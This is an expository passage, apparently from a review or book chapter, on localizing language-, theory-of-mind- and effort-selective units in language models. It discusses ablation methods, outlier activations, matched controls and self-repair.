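AlKhamissi and colleagues measure the damage with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Disabling 0.125% of units gave a *d* of 0.8 for language-selective units, conventionally a large effect, and 0.1 for random ones. The losses level off as the share of disabled units nears 1%, partly because the scores can't fall much further. Guessing gets half of the BLiMP pairs right, and with 1% of language-selective units disabled, four of the ten models scored within four points of 50%.

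Individual models differed widely from these averages. Disabling 0.125% of units, chosen for language selectivity, lowered Gemma-2B's score from 69.7% to 45.4% (46 units) but LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's only from 77.1% to 75.4% (163 units). Disabling a random 1% of units also lowered Gemma-2B's score, by about nine points. Still, when 1% of units were disabled, all ten models did much worse without their language-selective units than without random ones.

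The damage also varied across GLUE tasks. Models lost far more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and recognizing sentiment than on deciding whether a passage answers a question or what a pronoun refers to. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the last two tasks rely more on other units. Alternatively, some models may have had little to lose because they could barely do those tasks when intact. GPT2-Large averaged only 45% on GLUE when intact and lost about 5 points at the 1% level, whereas Phi-3.5-Mini started at 71% and lost about 24.

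The three sets of tests all concern language, so they can't show whether the units are needed only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues think the units are needed for other tasks too, because a model without them can't understand its input and so can't do any task presented in words. By contrast, people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason.

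A later experiment produced much narrower damage. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. They selected units inside the MLPs by their estimated effect on the model's answer rather than by how strongly they respond. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of units for one task with the values those units have on an altered version of the problem. Doing this with units selected for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on tasks that involve reasoning about numbers, people or physical objects.

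The two experiments differ in the models they use, the part of the network they target, how many units they disable, and how they select and disable them. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, but a model that loses language needn't lose everything else. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also question whether the damage in the first experiment comes from language units. They suspect that it comes from zeroing a few units with unusually large activations, an objection that the next section examines.

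### Responses to new texts

For the second step of functional localization, AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the selected units' responses to new texts. They used four conditions from brain research, which separate the meanings of words from the structure of sentences:

| Condition | Example | Word meanings | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | "The speech that the politician prepared…" | yes | yes |
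| Unconnected words | "In because new robbery soon…" | yes | no |
| Jabberwocky sentences | "After the bonter melivered the perlen…" | no | yes |
| Unconnected non-words | "Was during cusarist fick prell…" | no | no |

The Jabberwocky sentences keep small grammatical words such as "the" and replace the words that carry most of the meaning. The four conditions make a complete factorial design, without the kind of missing cell that Friston and colleagues objected to.

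The human language network responds most strongly to sentences, less to unconnected words and to Jabberwocky, and least to unconnected non-words. The selected units showed a similar pattern, averaged over the ten models. Randomly chosen units did not, so the pattern isn't just how any part of a language model responds to these texts.

The difference between sentences and non-words is the least surprising part of this pattern, because the localizer selected units that responded more to sentences than to non-words. Testing them on new texts checks that this preference wasn't peculiar to the original 480. The middle conditions are more informative. Unconnected words are complete and familiar, yet the units responded to them less strongly than to sentences. If the units had only been detecting complete words, as the 12-token limit might suggest, the two responses should have been about equal.

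The units also responded much less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. The researchers matched these texts to the other texts in number and token length. The human language network likewise responds only weakly to arithmetic and code. But equations and code differ from English sentences in many ways, including vocabulary and punctuation, so many accounts of what the units do could explain the weak response. The weak response also doesn't show that the model can solve an equation without these units.

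### Do the units predict brain activity?

Two systems could show a similar pattern of averages while treating individual sentences quite differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore compared the units with brain activity sentence by sentence. They gave the models the same sentences that people had read in a scanner, and fitted a ridge regression to predict the brain's response from the units' activations. (Ridge regression gives each unit a weight and penalizes large weights, which helps when there are many units and few sentences.) They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses to sentences left out of the fitting, and repeated this with ten different splits of the data.

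Earlier studies often tried many layers of a model and kept the one that best predicted brain data. A localizer avoids this by selecting units without using any brain data.

One set of recordings, Tuckute2024, contains five people's responses to 1,000 varied six-word sentences, averaged across the language network and across participants. The other, Pereira2018, comes from two experiments in which 15 people in all read short passages on 24 topics. Sentences from the same passage resemble one another, so the researchers never used sentences from one passage for both fitting and testing. Otherwise the regression might have made accurate predictions based only on the topic.

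The language-selective units predicted brain activity better than random units did, but only when the regression used few of them. The table gives the *p*-values from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "language" and "random" 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference:

| Recordings | 0.03125% of units | 0.0625% | 0.125% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
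| Pereira2018 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.138 | 0.548 | 0.195 | 0.084 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.004 | 0.013 | below 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.169 | 0.458 |

For Pereira2018, the advantage is no longer significant once the regression uses 0.125% of units, and for Tuckute2024 it disappears at 0.5%. At the smallest share, each model contributes only 11 to 64 units, so the choice of units matters a great deal. At 1%, each model contributes hundreds or thousands. Information about a sentence is spread widely through a language model, so almost any large sample of units probably contains enough of it for the regression.

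When 1% of units are selected, disabling them does the most damage, but random units predict brain activity about as well as the selected ones. Good prediction of brain activity is therefore a poor guide to whether the model depends on a set of units, which limits what the brain comparison can add to the ablation result.

It is also unclear which aspects of language drive the predictions. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi et al. (2025) concluded that the human language network is best modelled by formal aspects of language, such as grammar, rather than by uses of language, such as reasoning.

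### What changes between a brain and a network

The contrast is nearly the same in both systems, but four things around it change.

Localizers in brains rely on nearby cells having similar functions, but the order of units within a transformer layer has no meaning. Renumbering the positions in the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would give a network that behaves identically. A unit's only location is therefore its layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language-selective units cluster in some layers more than others, and that their distribution stays similar after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Such a cluster is only a high count of units in a layer, so it can't be outlined like a patch of cortex.

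A scanner's signal for the same sentence varies from one presentation to the next, whereas a network produces the same activations for the same text each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The standard deviations in Welch's formula therefore include measurement noise for a voxel, which more scanning can average out, but for a unit in a network they reflect real differences in how it responds to different texts. Running the same 240 sentences again would add nothing, so researchers who want a more dependable selection need new sentences.

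Selecting the top 1% of units across a whole model fixes the size of its "language network" in advance, so it can't reveal that one model has twice as many language-selective units as another, or that a model has none. In the brain, a localizer can help show how large a region is. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), for example, the posterior temporal language region averaged 344 voxels with a dependable signal across eight participants, while a language region in the inferior frontal gyrus averaged 63. EvLab also selects a fixed share of voxels, the top 10%, but only inside areas where many people have shown the effect.

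AlKhamissi and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, which they calculated for all 18 models. For each layer, they find the units that remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, add up 1 − *p* for those units, and divide by the number of units in the layer. A layer where a tenth of the units are clearly selective scores about 0.1. Unlike the top 1%, this index can differ between models, but the ablations don't use it.

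In a localizer run on a language model, the 240 items in each group are texts, and the model is the only subject. A high t-value is evidence that the unit would also respond more strongly to other sentences of the same kind than to control texts, but not that other models have such a unit.

AlKhamissi and colleagues deal with this by repeating the whole procedure on each model and averaging the results. But the ten models are less independent of one another than ten people drawn from a population would be, because GPT2-Large and GPT2-XL share a design, as do the two LLaMA-2 models, and companies train their models on similar text from the internet. None of the ten has more than 13 billion parameters. AlKhamissi and colleagues leave open whether every language model develops such units, and whether the training data or the training objective produces them.

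## Does disabling the selected units show that they produce the behaviour?

AlKhamissi and colleagues showed that a language model loses its grammatical ability when its language-selective units are disabled, but a drop in performance after ablation can have several causes. The units may carry out the function under test. They may do something more general that every task needs, like unit A in the arithmetic example, which signalled that a question had ended. The ablation may put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that they fail regardless of what the units did. Or the test may be so fragile that almost any damage lowers the score.

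Disabling an equal number of random units helps show whether a test is so fragile that any damage would lower the score, but it does little to show whether the model needs the selected units for many other tasks too. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a handful of neurons severely impaired 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Scores fell to zero on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions. A researcher who had tested these models only on grammar might have concluded that the neurons were specialized for grammar.

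### Three ways to disable a unit

To ablate a unit, the researcher runs the model on a text, replaces the unit's activation with another value, and lets the later layers compute from that value. The kinds of ablation differ only in the replacement value.

In *zero ablation*, the researcher replaces the unit's activation with zero. In *mean ablation*, the replacement is the unit's average activation over a reference collection of texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples and calculates a separate average for each position in the text. In *resample ablation*, the replacement is the unit's activation at the same position in another text from the collection. The researcher repeats this with many other texts and averages the damage. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, mean ablation averages the activations, whereas resampling averages the effects of different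 activations.

Here is what each method does to two invented units, one with a normal value of about 40 and one with a normal value of about 0.5:

| | Large unit | Small unit |
|---|---|---|
| Range across texts | 38 to 42 | 0 to 1 |
| Average | 40 | 0.5 |
| Value on this text | 41 | 0.7 |
| Value on another text | 39 | 0.2 |
| Change after zero ablation | −41 | −0.7 |
| Change after mean ablation | −1 | −0.2 |
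| Change after resample ablation | −2 | −0.5 |

For the small unit, the three methods make similar changes. For the large one, zeroing makes a change about ten times its normal range, and the later layers were never trained without the unit.

The disturbance also spreads to the other units. Before a transformer layer does its work, it usually rescales the residual stream to a standard overall size. Many models do this by dividing every number by the root mean square of the list:

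$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_n^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers: one is 40, one is 0.5, and the other 4,094 are all 1 or −1. The root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1600 + 0.25 + 4094}{4096}} \approx 1.179$$

Setting the 0.5 to zero leaves the root mean square almost unchanged, so the other numbers reach the next layer only about 0.002% larger. Setting the 40 to zero lowers the root mean square to about 1.000, which makes the other numbers about 18% larger. If three units had the value 40, setting all three to zero would make the rest about 47% larger. That could hurt performance even if none of the three was involved in the task.

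Mean and resample ablation largely avoid this problem, but what they remove depends on the reference texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete information that varies across those texts and preserve whatever is constant. Suppose a unit averages 3 for sentences and 1 for non-words. If the researcher averages over sentences only, the ablated unit stays at 3, and later layers still receive the normal signal for a sentence. Removing that signal requires reference texts that include non-words as well. A mean can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is always either −5 or 5 may average zero.

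Zeroing isn't always harsher than mean ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly less damage in image-recognition networks, perhaps because their units are often at zero anyway.

The choice of ablation method can change the size of an effect several times over. Han and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5-32B, after selecting units for language tasks by their estimated effect on the answer. Accuracy on other language tasks fell by 6.2 percentage points with mean ablation, 8.5 with zeroing, and 19.6 with *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the replacement value from an altered version of the problem. Han and colleagues expected the larger drop because a value from a problem with a different answer misleads the model, rather than only withholding information. All three methods still affected language far more than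 reasoning.

### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues doubt that the first language-network experiment found a language network. They point out that certain outlier units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that storing those values less precisely, without removing them, is enough to ruin a model's performance. They argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select these units, and that zeroing them would harm the model on any task.

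*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied outlier units in the last layer of several models. Zeroing them caused a large drop in prediction accuracy in most models, while zeroing the same number of random units in that layer never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. So disabling a selected set that contained a few outliers could do far more damage than disabling a random set, even if the selected set had no special connection to language.

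The claim about selection is weaker because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by their *t*-statistic, which doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations. Large activations alone therefore can't get a unit selected.

The localizer may still favour some outliers because it ignores minus signs. If a unit's activations centre on 0.5 for sentences and −0.5 for non-words, with the same spread, the difference disappears when the signs are dropped. If they centre on 40.5 and 39.5 instead, the whole difference remains. This gives an advantage to units whose activations stay far from zero, as those of some outliers do.

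Outliers might also genuinely respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words. The last-layer outliers push models towards predicting frequent words, which are probably better guesses after an English sentence than after a string of non-words. The contrast could correctly select a unit that does this, but zeroing the unit would damage much more than grammar.

Random controls would seldom reveal the problem. Suppose one position in the residual stream is an outlier in all 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B, so that 32 of its 131,072 units are outliers. A random draw of 0.125% of the units, the smallest share AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, would include at least one outlier only about 4% of the time. Disabling the selected units already did a lot of damage at that share.

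### What the closest follow-up shows

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used the same localizer on grammar and repeated the ablations with different numbers of units. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Share of units set to zero | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

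When the share of units disabled rises from 1% to 5%, the damage from disabling random units grows more than sevenfold, and most of the selected units' advantage disappears. The outlier account would predict this, since a random 5% of units in the example above would include an outlier about 81% of the time. But the damage from disabling ordinary units could also grow faster than the number disabled, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

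The paper's control with falsely labelled sentences, designed partly to detect outliers, rules out outlier units that rank at the top whatever the contrast is. It can't rule out an outlier that responds more strongly to grammatical sentences, because that difference disappears when the labels are false.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with what they call mean ablation. They replaced the value of each disabled unit with a single average over all the units in all the layers, rather than with that unit's own average. In most of the models this average was almost zero, so a unit with a normal value of 40 still lost nearly all of it. For five of the seven models, the drops from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated.

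Replacing the selected units' values this way lowered accuracy by 7.88 points, and doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82, a much smaller gap than with zeroing. The average was often well away from zero in GPT2-XL, so setting random units to it may itself have done harm. Either way, the check doesn't resolve the objection, because it doesn't keep outlier units close to their own normal values.

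To settle the question, researchers could match each selected unit with an unselected unit of similar typical size in the same layer, then zero the unselected units as controls. If zeroing these controls did as much damage as zeroing the selected units, size would explain the original result, but if it did little damage, the objection would fail. Researchers could also set each selected unit to its own average, which removes what varies between texts and leaves the unit's size nearly intact. Nobody appears to have published either test on the language-selective units, so the objection remains open.

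### Choosing fair controls

*Matched controls* are unselected components that resemble the selected ones in every respect thought to matter except the function being tested. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) matched them by layer. Disabling 5,228 neurons chosen for their link to grammatical categories changed the category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% when the same number of randomly chosen neurons were disabled in each layer. The neurons' layer therefore can't explain the effect, but their size still could. The score also counts any change of category as damage, so a model that produced nonsense would score high.

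*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has a procedure for matching both location and size. It zeroes 1,000 individual weights, the numbers a model multiplies its activations by, and builds the control like this:

1. Within each table of weights in the model, sort the weights by size into ten equal groups.
2. Count how many of the selected weights fall into each group.
3. Draw the same number of unselected weights at random from the same group.

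Researchers could do the same with units, using layers instead of tables of weights, but ten groups would be too coarse for outliers. In a layer of 4,096 units, the top group would contain about 410, and the control for a unit at 40 might be a unit at 3. Each outlier needs its own control of similar size. If the layer has no such unit, researchers can leave the outlier running and disable only the rest of the selected set.

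Researchers should also measure the size of a unit's activation at every token where they disable it. The language localizer reads activations only at the last token, and a unit's activation can be moderate there but very large elsewhere. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* leaves the first token's activation untouched because it is the same for every text and so carries no information about the input.

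Experiments on other components show that using a matched control can change a conclusion. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studied an extremely large activation in a model with 51 million parameters. When the researchers inflated it, further training pulled it back much more strongly than it pulled back a small random channel, which made it look as if the model were regulating that activation in particular. But training responded similarly when they inflated the 16 largest channels together, with the same change in overall size, so the stronger pull came from the activation's magnitude.

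The result also depends on which measure of size researchers use to match the comparison units. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), disabling one attention head did 2.8 times as much damage as disabling heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as disabling heads with similarly large output weights. Output weights determine how strongly a head's result enters the residual stream, so matching on activations alone missed a relevant difference.

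Other effects remain when the controls are matched. A *sparse autoencoder* represents a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that respond to one token with random features of similar size. Disabling the single-token features did more damage, even among the quarter with the smallest activations. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found that disabling neurons with large weights harmed a model but didn't cause the complete collapse that came from disabling its "keystone" neurons. We therefore can't guess how a matched control would turn out for the language network.

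Researchers also need enough random sets, because a few may include vital units by chance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the neurons it linked to each of 16 concepts with 320 random sets. At the end of training, disabling the selected neurons did more damage than disabling any of the random sets for 8 of the 16 concepts. The smallest possible *p*-value with 320 random sets is 1/321, or about 0.003, compared with 1/4 for the three random sets that AlKhamissi and colleagues drew for each model.

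### A function that should survive

Even perfectly matched controls can't show that the selected units serve language in particular. To show this, researchers need to test a second function that should survive the ablation. This test also protects against outliers, since ablating a unit that every task depends on would harm both functions.

Han and colleagues provide this kind of evidence. When they zeroed the language units in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks but only 0.7 on reasoning tasks. Disabling an outlier that the whole model depends on couldn't produce that pattern. In their writing, models with disabled language units made errors of grammar and word form but largely kept their ability to reason, while those with disabled physical-reasoning units wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

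Language tasks might simply be more fragile than reasoning tasks, so a double dissociation is needed here too. These are the drops in accuracy from counterfactual ablation, in percentage points, averaged over the six models:

| Domain | Its tasks, without its own units | Other tasks, without its units | Its tasks, without other domains' units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
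| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The drops in the first column come from tasks other than the one used to select the units, so circular analysis doesn't explain them. The dissociation is strong in both directions for language and formal reasoning, weaker for physical reasoning, and not statistically significant in either direction for social reasoning. These results are good evidence that large language models contain separable sets of units for some functions. They don't show that a localizer would find those units, because Han and colleagues selected units that already seemed to affect the answer.

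Disabling selected units may do more damage than disabling random ones without showing a dissociation, in which disabling different sets impairs different abilities. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) selected units associated with two language disorders: Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense. Disabling either set lowered a model's score on a clinical language test more than disabling random units did. In an ordinary transformer, though, disabling more units from either set soon led to similarly low scores. The scores stayed further apart in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks.

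Errors that resemble those of patients are also weak evidence that the selected units produce the behaviour. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), damaging random units reproduced patients' overall pattern of naming errors as well as damaging units chosen with a localizer did. The location, extent and strength of the damage mattered more than which particular units it affected.

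### Can the units do the job alone?

These controls all test whether the units are necessary. Hanna and colleagues point out that ablating a set of units can lower performance even when the set leaves out other units that matter, so researchers also need to test whether the selected units are sufficient to produce the behaviour.

A sufficiency test keeps the selected components running and disables everything else. Zeroing the rest would usually destroy the model, so researchers replace it with activations from a corrupted input that calls for a different answer. To test subject-verb agreement, they might use "The keys on the cabinet" as the original and "The key on the cabinet" as the corrupted version. If the selected components contain everything relevant, the model should still choose "are". *Faithfulness* measures how much of the original behaviour remains:

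$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the intact model's preference for the right answer, $m_\emptyset$ is its preference when it receives only the corrupted input, and $m_C$ is its preference when only the selected components receive the original input. If these are 4, −4 and 2.8, then $F = 6.8/8 = 0.85$, so the components recover 85% of the behaviour. A value above 1 would mean the researcher has left out components that work against the right answer.

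Hanna and colleagues used this measure to find *circuits*, small subgraphs that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. A circuit is sufficient for the behaviour only with the rest of the model in place, because the disabled parts still supply whatever the two inputs, both English phrases of the same form, have in common.

### When other components compensate

A small drop after ablation is also ambiguous. *The Hydra Effect* describes language models in which disabling one attention layer leads another to compensate, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a case of *overdetermination*, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Units C and D in the arithmetic example are a simple case, since both always compute every sum. In the hydra effect, the remaining component also changes what it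 does after the other is disabled.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is disabled. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the correct next token. If disabling it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. Across a million tokens of text, Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, compensated to some degree for many of its heads. The effect also appeared in models of other sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete.

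Even heads in the last layer showed it, although no other attention or MLP layer comes after them. Rescaling could explain part of this. Disabling a head can shrink the residual stream, and the final rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If the rest of the stream favours the same token, that token's score partly recovers. The arithmetic is the same as for the unit at 40, but here the rescaling hides damage instead of causing it.

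Further training can also undo an ablation. In the 51-million-parameter model, a massive activation returned after researchers removed it. Someone who deletes a component to change a model's behaviour would therefore need to check again after any later training.

In the grammar experiment, zeroing the selected 1% of units lowered DeepSeek-7B's accuracy by an average of 0.76 points, compared with 20.91 for Gemma-3-4B. DeepSeek may not use the selected units for grammar, or other units may take over when they are disabled. Measuring how the remaining components' contributions change would help distinguish these explanations, but it would miss a backup like unit D, whose contribution stays the same after the damage. To find that kind of backup, researchers have to disable components together. With 131,072 units there are about 8.6 billion possible pairs, so they need some idea beforehand of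 which components back each other up.

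## Which other functions have been localized in networks?

Besides localizers for language, researchers have run localizers for reasoning about other people's minds, mental effort, individual rules of grammar, and visual categories such as faces and scenes. Grammar localizers find units that most of the tested models depend on, whereas localizers for mental states and effort have often selected units that matter no more than random ones.

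### Two contrasts from brain research

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. Its standard localizer compares false-belief stories with false-photograph stories. In one false-belief story, a family goes home during a tied game because they expect rain to postpone it. The rain stops, the game ends 5–3, and the participant judges whether the family arrives home believing the score is 5–3. In a false-photograph story, a picture, map or text shows the world as it used to be. In one, novels from the early 1900s describe a country's economic success. A plague then ruins the economy, and the participant judges whether the novels show a wealthy country.

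False-belief stories and control stories both require keeping an outdated version of events apart from the current one, but only in the false-belief stories is the outdated version something a person believes. The false-belief stories are also about people with plans, and their questions use words like "believing", while the control stories are mostly about documents. A unit that responds to people, or to that vocabulary, could therefore respond more strongly to the false-belief stories without reasoning about minds.

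The other localizer targets the multiple demand system and is meant to isolate mental effort by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. In the version for people, hard sums come to more than 20 (such as 18 + 5) and easy ones to less than 10 (such as 4 + 2). For language models, AlKhamissi and colleagues used addition and subtraction problems, with numbers between 100 and 200 for the hard ones and between 1 and 20 for the easy ones. The operations are the same in both sets, so the difference should reflect effort.

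The hard problems also contain longer numbers, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would look like an effort unit. It is also unclear at what point problems become hard for a language model. One of the easy problems, 7 + 15, would have counted as hard in the version of the test for people.

### Mixed first results

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran both localizers on ten models trained to follow instructions. They averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens of a problem or story and set the top 1% of units to zero. They reported specialization for effort in three models and for theory of mind in four, whereas the language localizer had worked in all ten.

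To test for effort, they used MATH, a set of 4,914 multiple-choice questions at five levels of difficulty. If the selected units support demanding thought, disabling them should do more damage as the questions get harder. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three models in which the researchers saw this pattern:

| Model | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
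|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | −14.0 | −9.2 | −6.6 | −6.7 | −4.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | +2.8 | −7.4 | −5.3 | −3.9 | −5.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | −4.4 | −2.6 | −5.5 | −3.0 | −3.3 |

The losses don't grow steadily with difficulty in any of these models, and in Phi-3.5-Mini they shrink. Scores on the hardest questions may have had little room to fall, since guessing gets 25% right and the intact Phi-3.5-Mini scored only 32%. Its overall score is better evidence that the units matter, since it fell by about 8 points with the selected units disabled and rose slightly with random ones disabled. Averaged over all ten models, however, disabling the selected units lowered the score by 3.2 points, and disabling random units lowered it by 1.8.

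ToMi, the test for theory of mind, consists of short stories in which someone moves an object, and the model has to say where a character believes the object is. The right answer is the old location if the character was away during the move (a false belief) and the new location if the character was watching (a true belief). When the researchers disabled the selected units, four models lost 14 to 16 points on the false-belief questions, compared with 4 to 10 points for random units. Their scores on true-belief questions changed by at most four points.

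That looks like a specific loss of reasoning about false beliefs, but a change in answering habits could also produce it. A damaged model that names the object's current location more often will fail false-belief questions and still pass true-belief ones. Something like this seems to have happened to Phi-3.5-Mini. Its false-belief score fell from 51% to 18% while its true-belief score rose from 86% to at least 97%, and the results were nearly the same whether the disabled units were selected or random. In Qwen2.5-3B, disabling random units lowered the false-belief score from 82% to 47%, while disabling selected units lowered it only to 77%.

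### A larger test

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and two colleagues tried the same two localizers on 11 language models and five vision-language models. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. Each condition had 10 stories or 100 arithmetic problems.

For each localizer, the researchers zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, drawn 15 times per model. They tested theory of mind on ToMi's false-belief questions and on two harder sets, one with longer stories and one with conversations that characters join and leave. For mathematics, they used MATH and two sets of questions about images. The models had to write the letter of the right answer, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues had compared the probabilities of the candidate answers.

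Disabling the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than disabling the bottom or random units on any of the tests. On MATH, disabling the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than disabling either of the other sets. Jamaa and colleagues also disabled the units selected by the arithmetic localizer and tested the models on theory of mind. On all three sets of questions, this lowered accuracy more than disabling the units selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

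The bottom units could easily matter for mathematics, which would explain the damage from zeroing them. The paper describes them as the least active units, but its appendix defines them as the units with the lowest *t*-values, which are those with the most reliably higher activations in the control condition. The formulas also use signed activations. A unit that averages −3 for hard arithmetic and −1 for easy arithmetic, with little variation, will therefore have a very low *t*-value and land in the bottom set, although its activation is three times as large in magnitude for hard problems. Units with *t*-values near zero would be a better control for irrelevance.

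This ambiguity doesn't explain the localizers' failure, because disabling the top units also did no more damage than disabling random ones, where the ambiguity doesn't arise. The comparison between the two localizers is also hard to explain if each found what it was meant to find. Perhaps the arithmetic localizer selected units that the models need for answering any question. It also used ten times as many items, so chance affected its selection less.

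Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the arithmetic localizer. For the theory-of-mind localizer, they suggest adding a second contrast, between stories with and without pain, and selecting only the units that both contrasts identify. They also suggest measuring activations inside the layers, since reasoning may depend on steps that don't show up in a layer's output.

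### More stories and stated predictions

*On Emergent Social World Models* followed the first of these suggestions, with a larger and more varied set of stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for *pragmatic reasoning*, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony.

GPT-5 wrote 100 new items for each condition, 1,400 in all, based on materials that had activated the theory-of-mind regions in people. The items form four groups, covering beliefs and desires, communication, economic games, and moral responsibility. Together they cover seven subcategories of theory of mind: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what a character can see or hear), and non-literal communication.

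Some of these contrasts are much tighter than the one between beliefs and photographs. In one of the economic games, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target item asks what Ben believes about the offer, while the control item tells the same story but asks how much money he ends up with. Only the question and its answers differ, so a unit can't pass just because it responds to people or money.

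For groups with several control conditions, the researchers also tried a stricter rule from brain imaging. For each unit, they calculated a *t*-value for every pairing of a target and control condition, and kept the lowest. Suppose a unit scores 6 when false-belief stories are compared with photograph stories, but only 0.5 when they are compared with descriptions of people. The strict rule rejects it because it may just respond to people. When the researchers disabled the units selected by the strict rule and those selected by the ordinary rule, they could not tell the effects apart.

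For each of the eight localizers, they zeroed the significant units in 20 models, up to 1% of each model, and compared the damage with that from an equal number of units whose *t*-values were closest to zero. Each model took only the reasoning tests on which it had scored above chance when intact. The researchers stated six predictions and estimated the effects over all models and localizers together:

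| Prediction about disabling the selected units | Estimate | 95% interval | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind scores fall | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| They fall more than with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Yes |
| Pragmatic scores fall | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Yes |
| They fall more than with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Scores on general language tests do not fall | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | Yes |
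| Pragmatic scores fall more than language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | No |

The researchers rightly call their evidence "suggestive". The selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 in total, but by only 0.06 more than the control units did, so the controls seem to have done roughly three quarters as much damage. This type of regression normally measures effects in log-odds, and a difference of 0.06 on that scale is at most about 1.5 percentage points.

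The fifth prediction is also weakly supported. The interval runs up to 0.35, so language scores may have fallen as much as theory-of-mind scores did. Without the sixth prediction, there is no dissociation between social reasoning and language, and the selected units could help with understanding text in general.

The results also depended on the localizer. Of the eight, only the two based on beliefs and desires (one of them marginally) and the one based on economic games did more damage than their controls to both kinds of reasoning. The localizers based on communication, which should have been closest to pragmatic reasoning, did not. The moral localizer also failed this test, even though the preference of its selected units held up in at least nine of ten checks on new items. Evidently, a localizer can make a repeatable selection of units that aren't especially important to the model's performance.

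A further experiment offers another explanation of what the three successful localizers found. Disabling their units harmed *entity tracking*, the ability to keep track of where objects are as they move during a story, about as much as it harmed social reasoning. Following a false-belief story also requires this ability. Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning may therefore share units for following a story rather than for thinking about minds.

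Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared test scores across 48 models, without disabling anything. Models that did well at theory of mind tended to do well at pragmatic reasoning, with a correlation of 0.68. When the analysis controlled for size and training, a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its scores on two language tests did. A shared mechanism could explain these results, but so could a broader reasoning ability that raises both scores.

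### Grammatical agreement

Grammar allows much tighter contrasts than stories do. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they obey a rule, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They localized 67 phenomena this way, then examined which of them share units.

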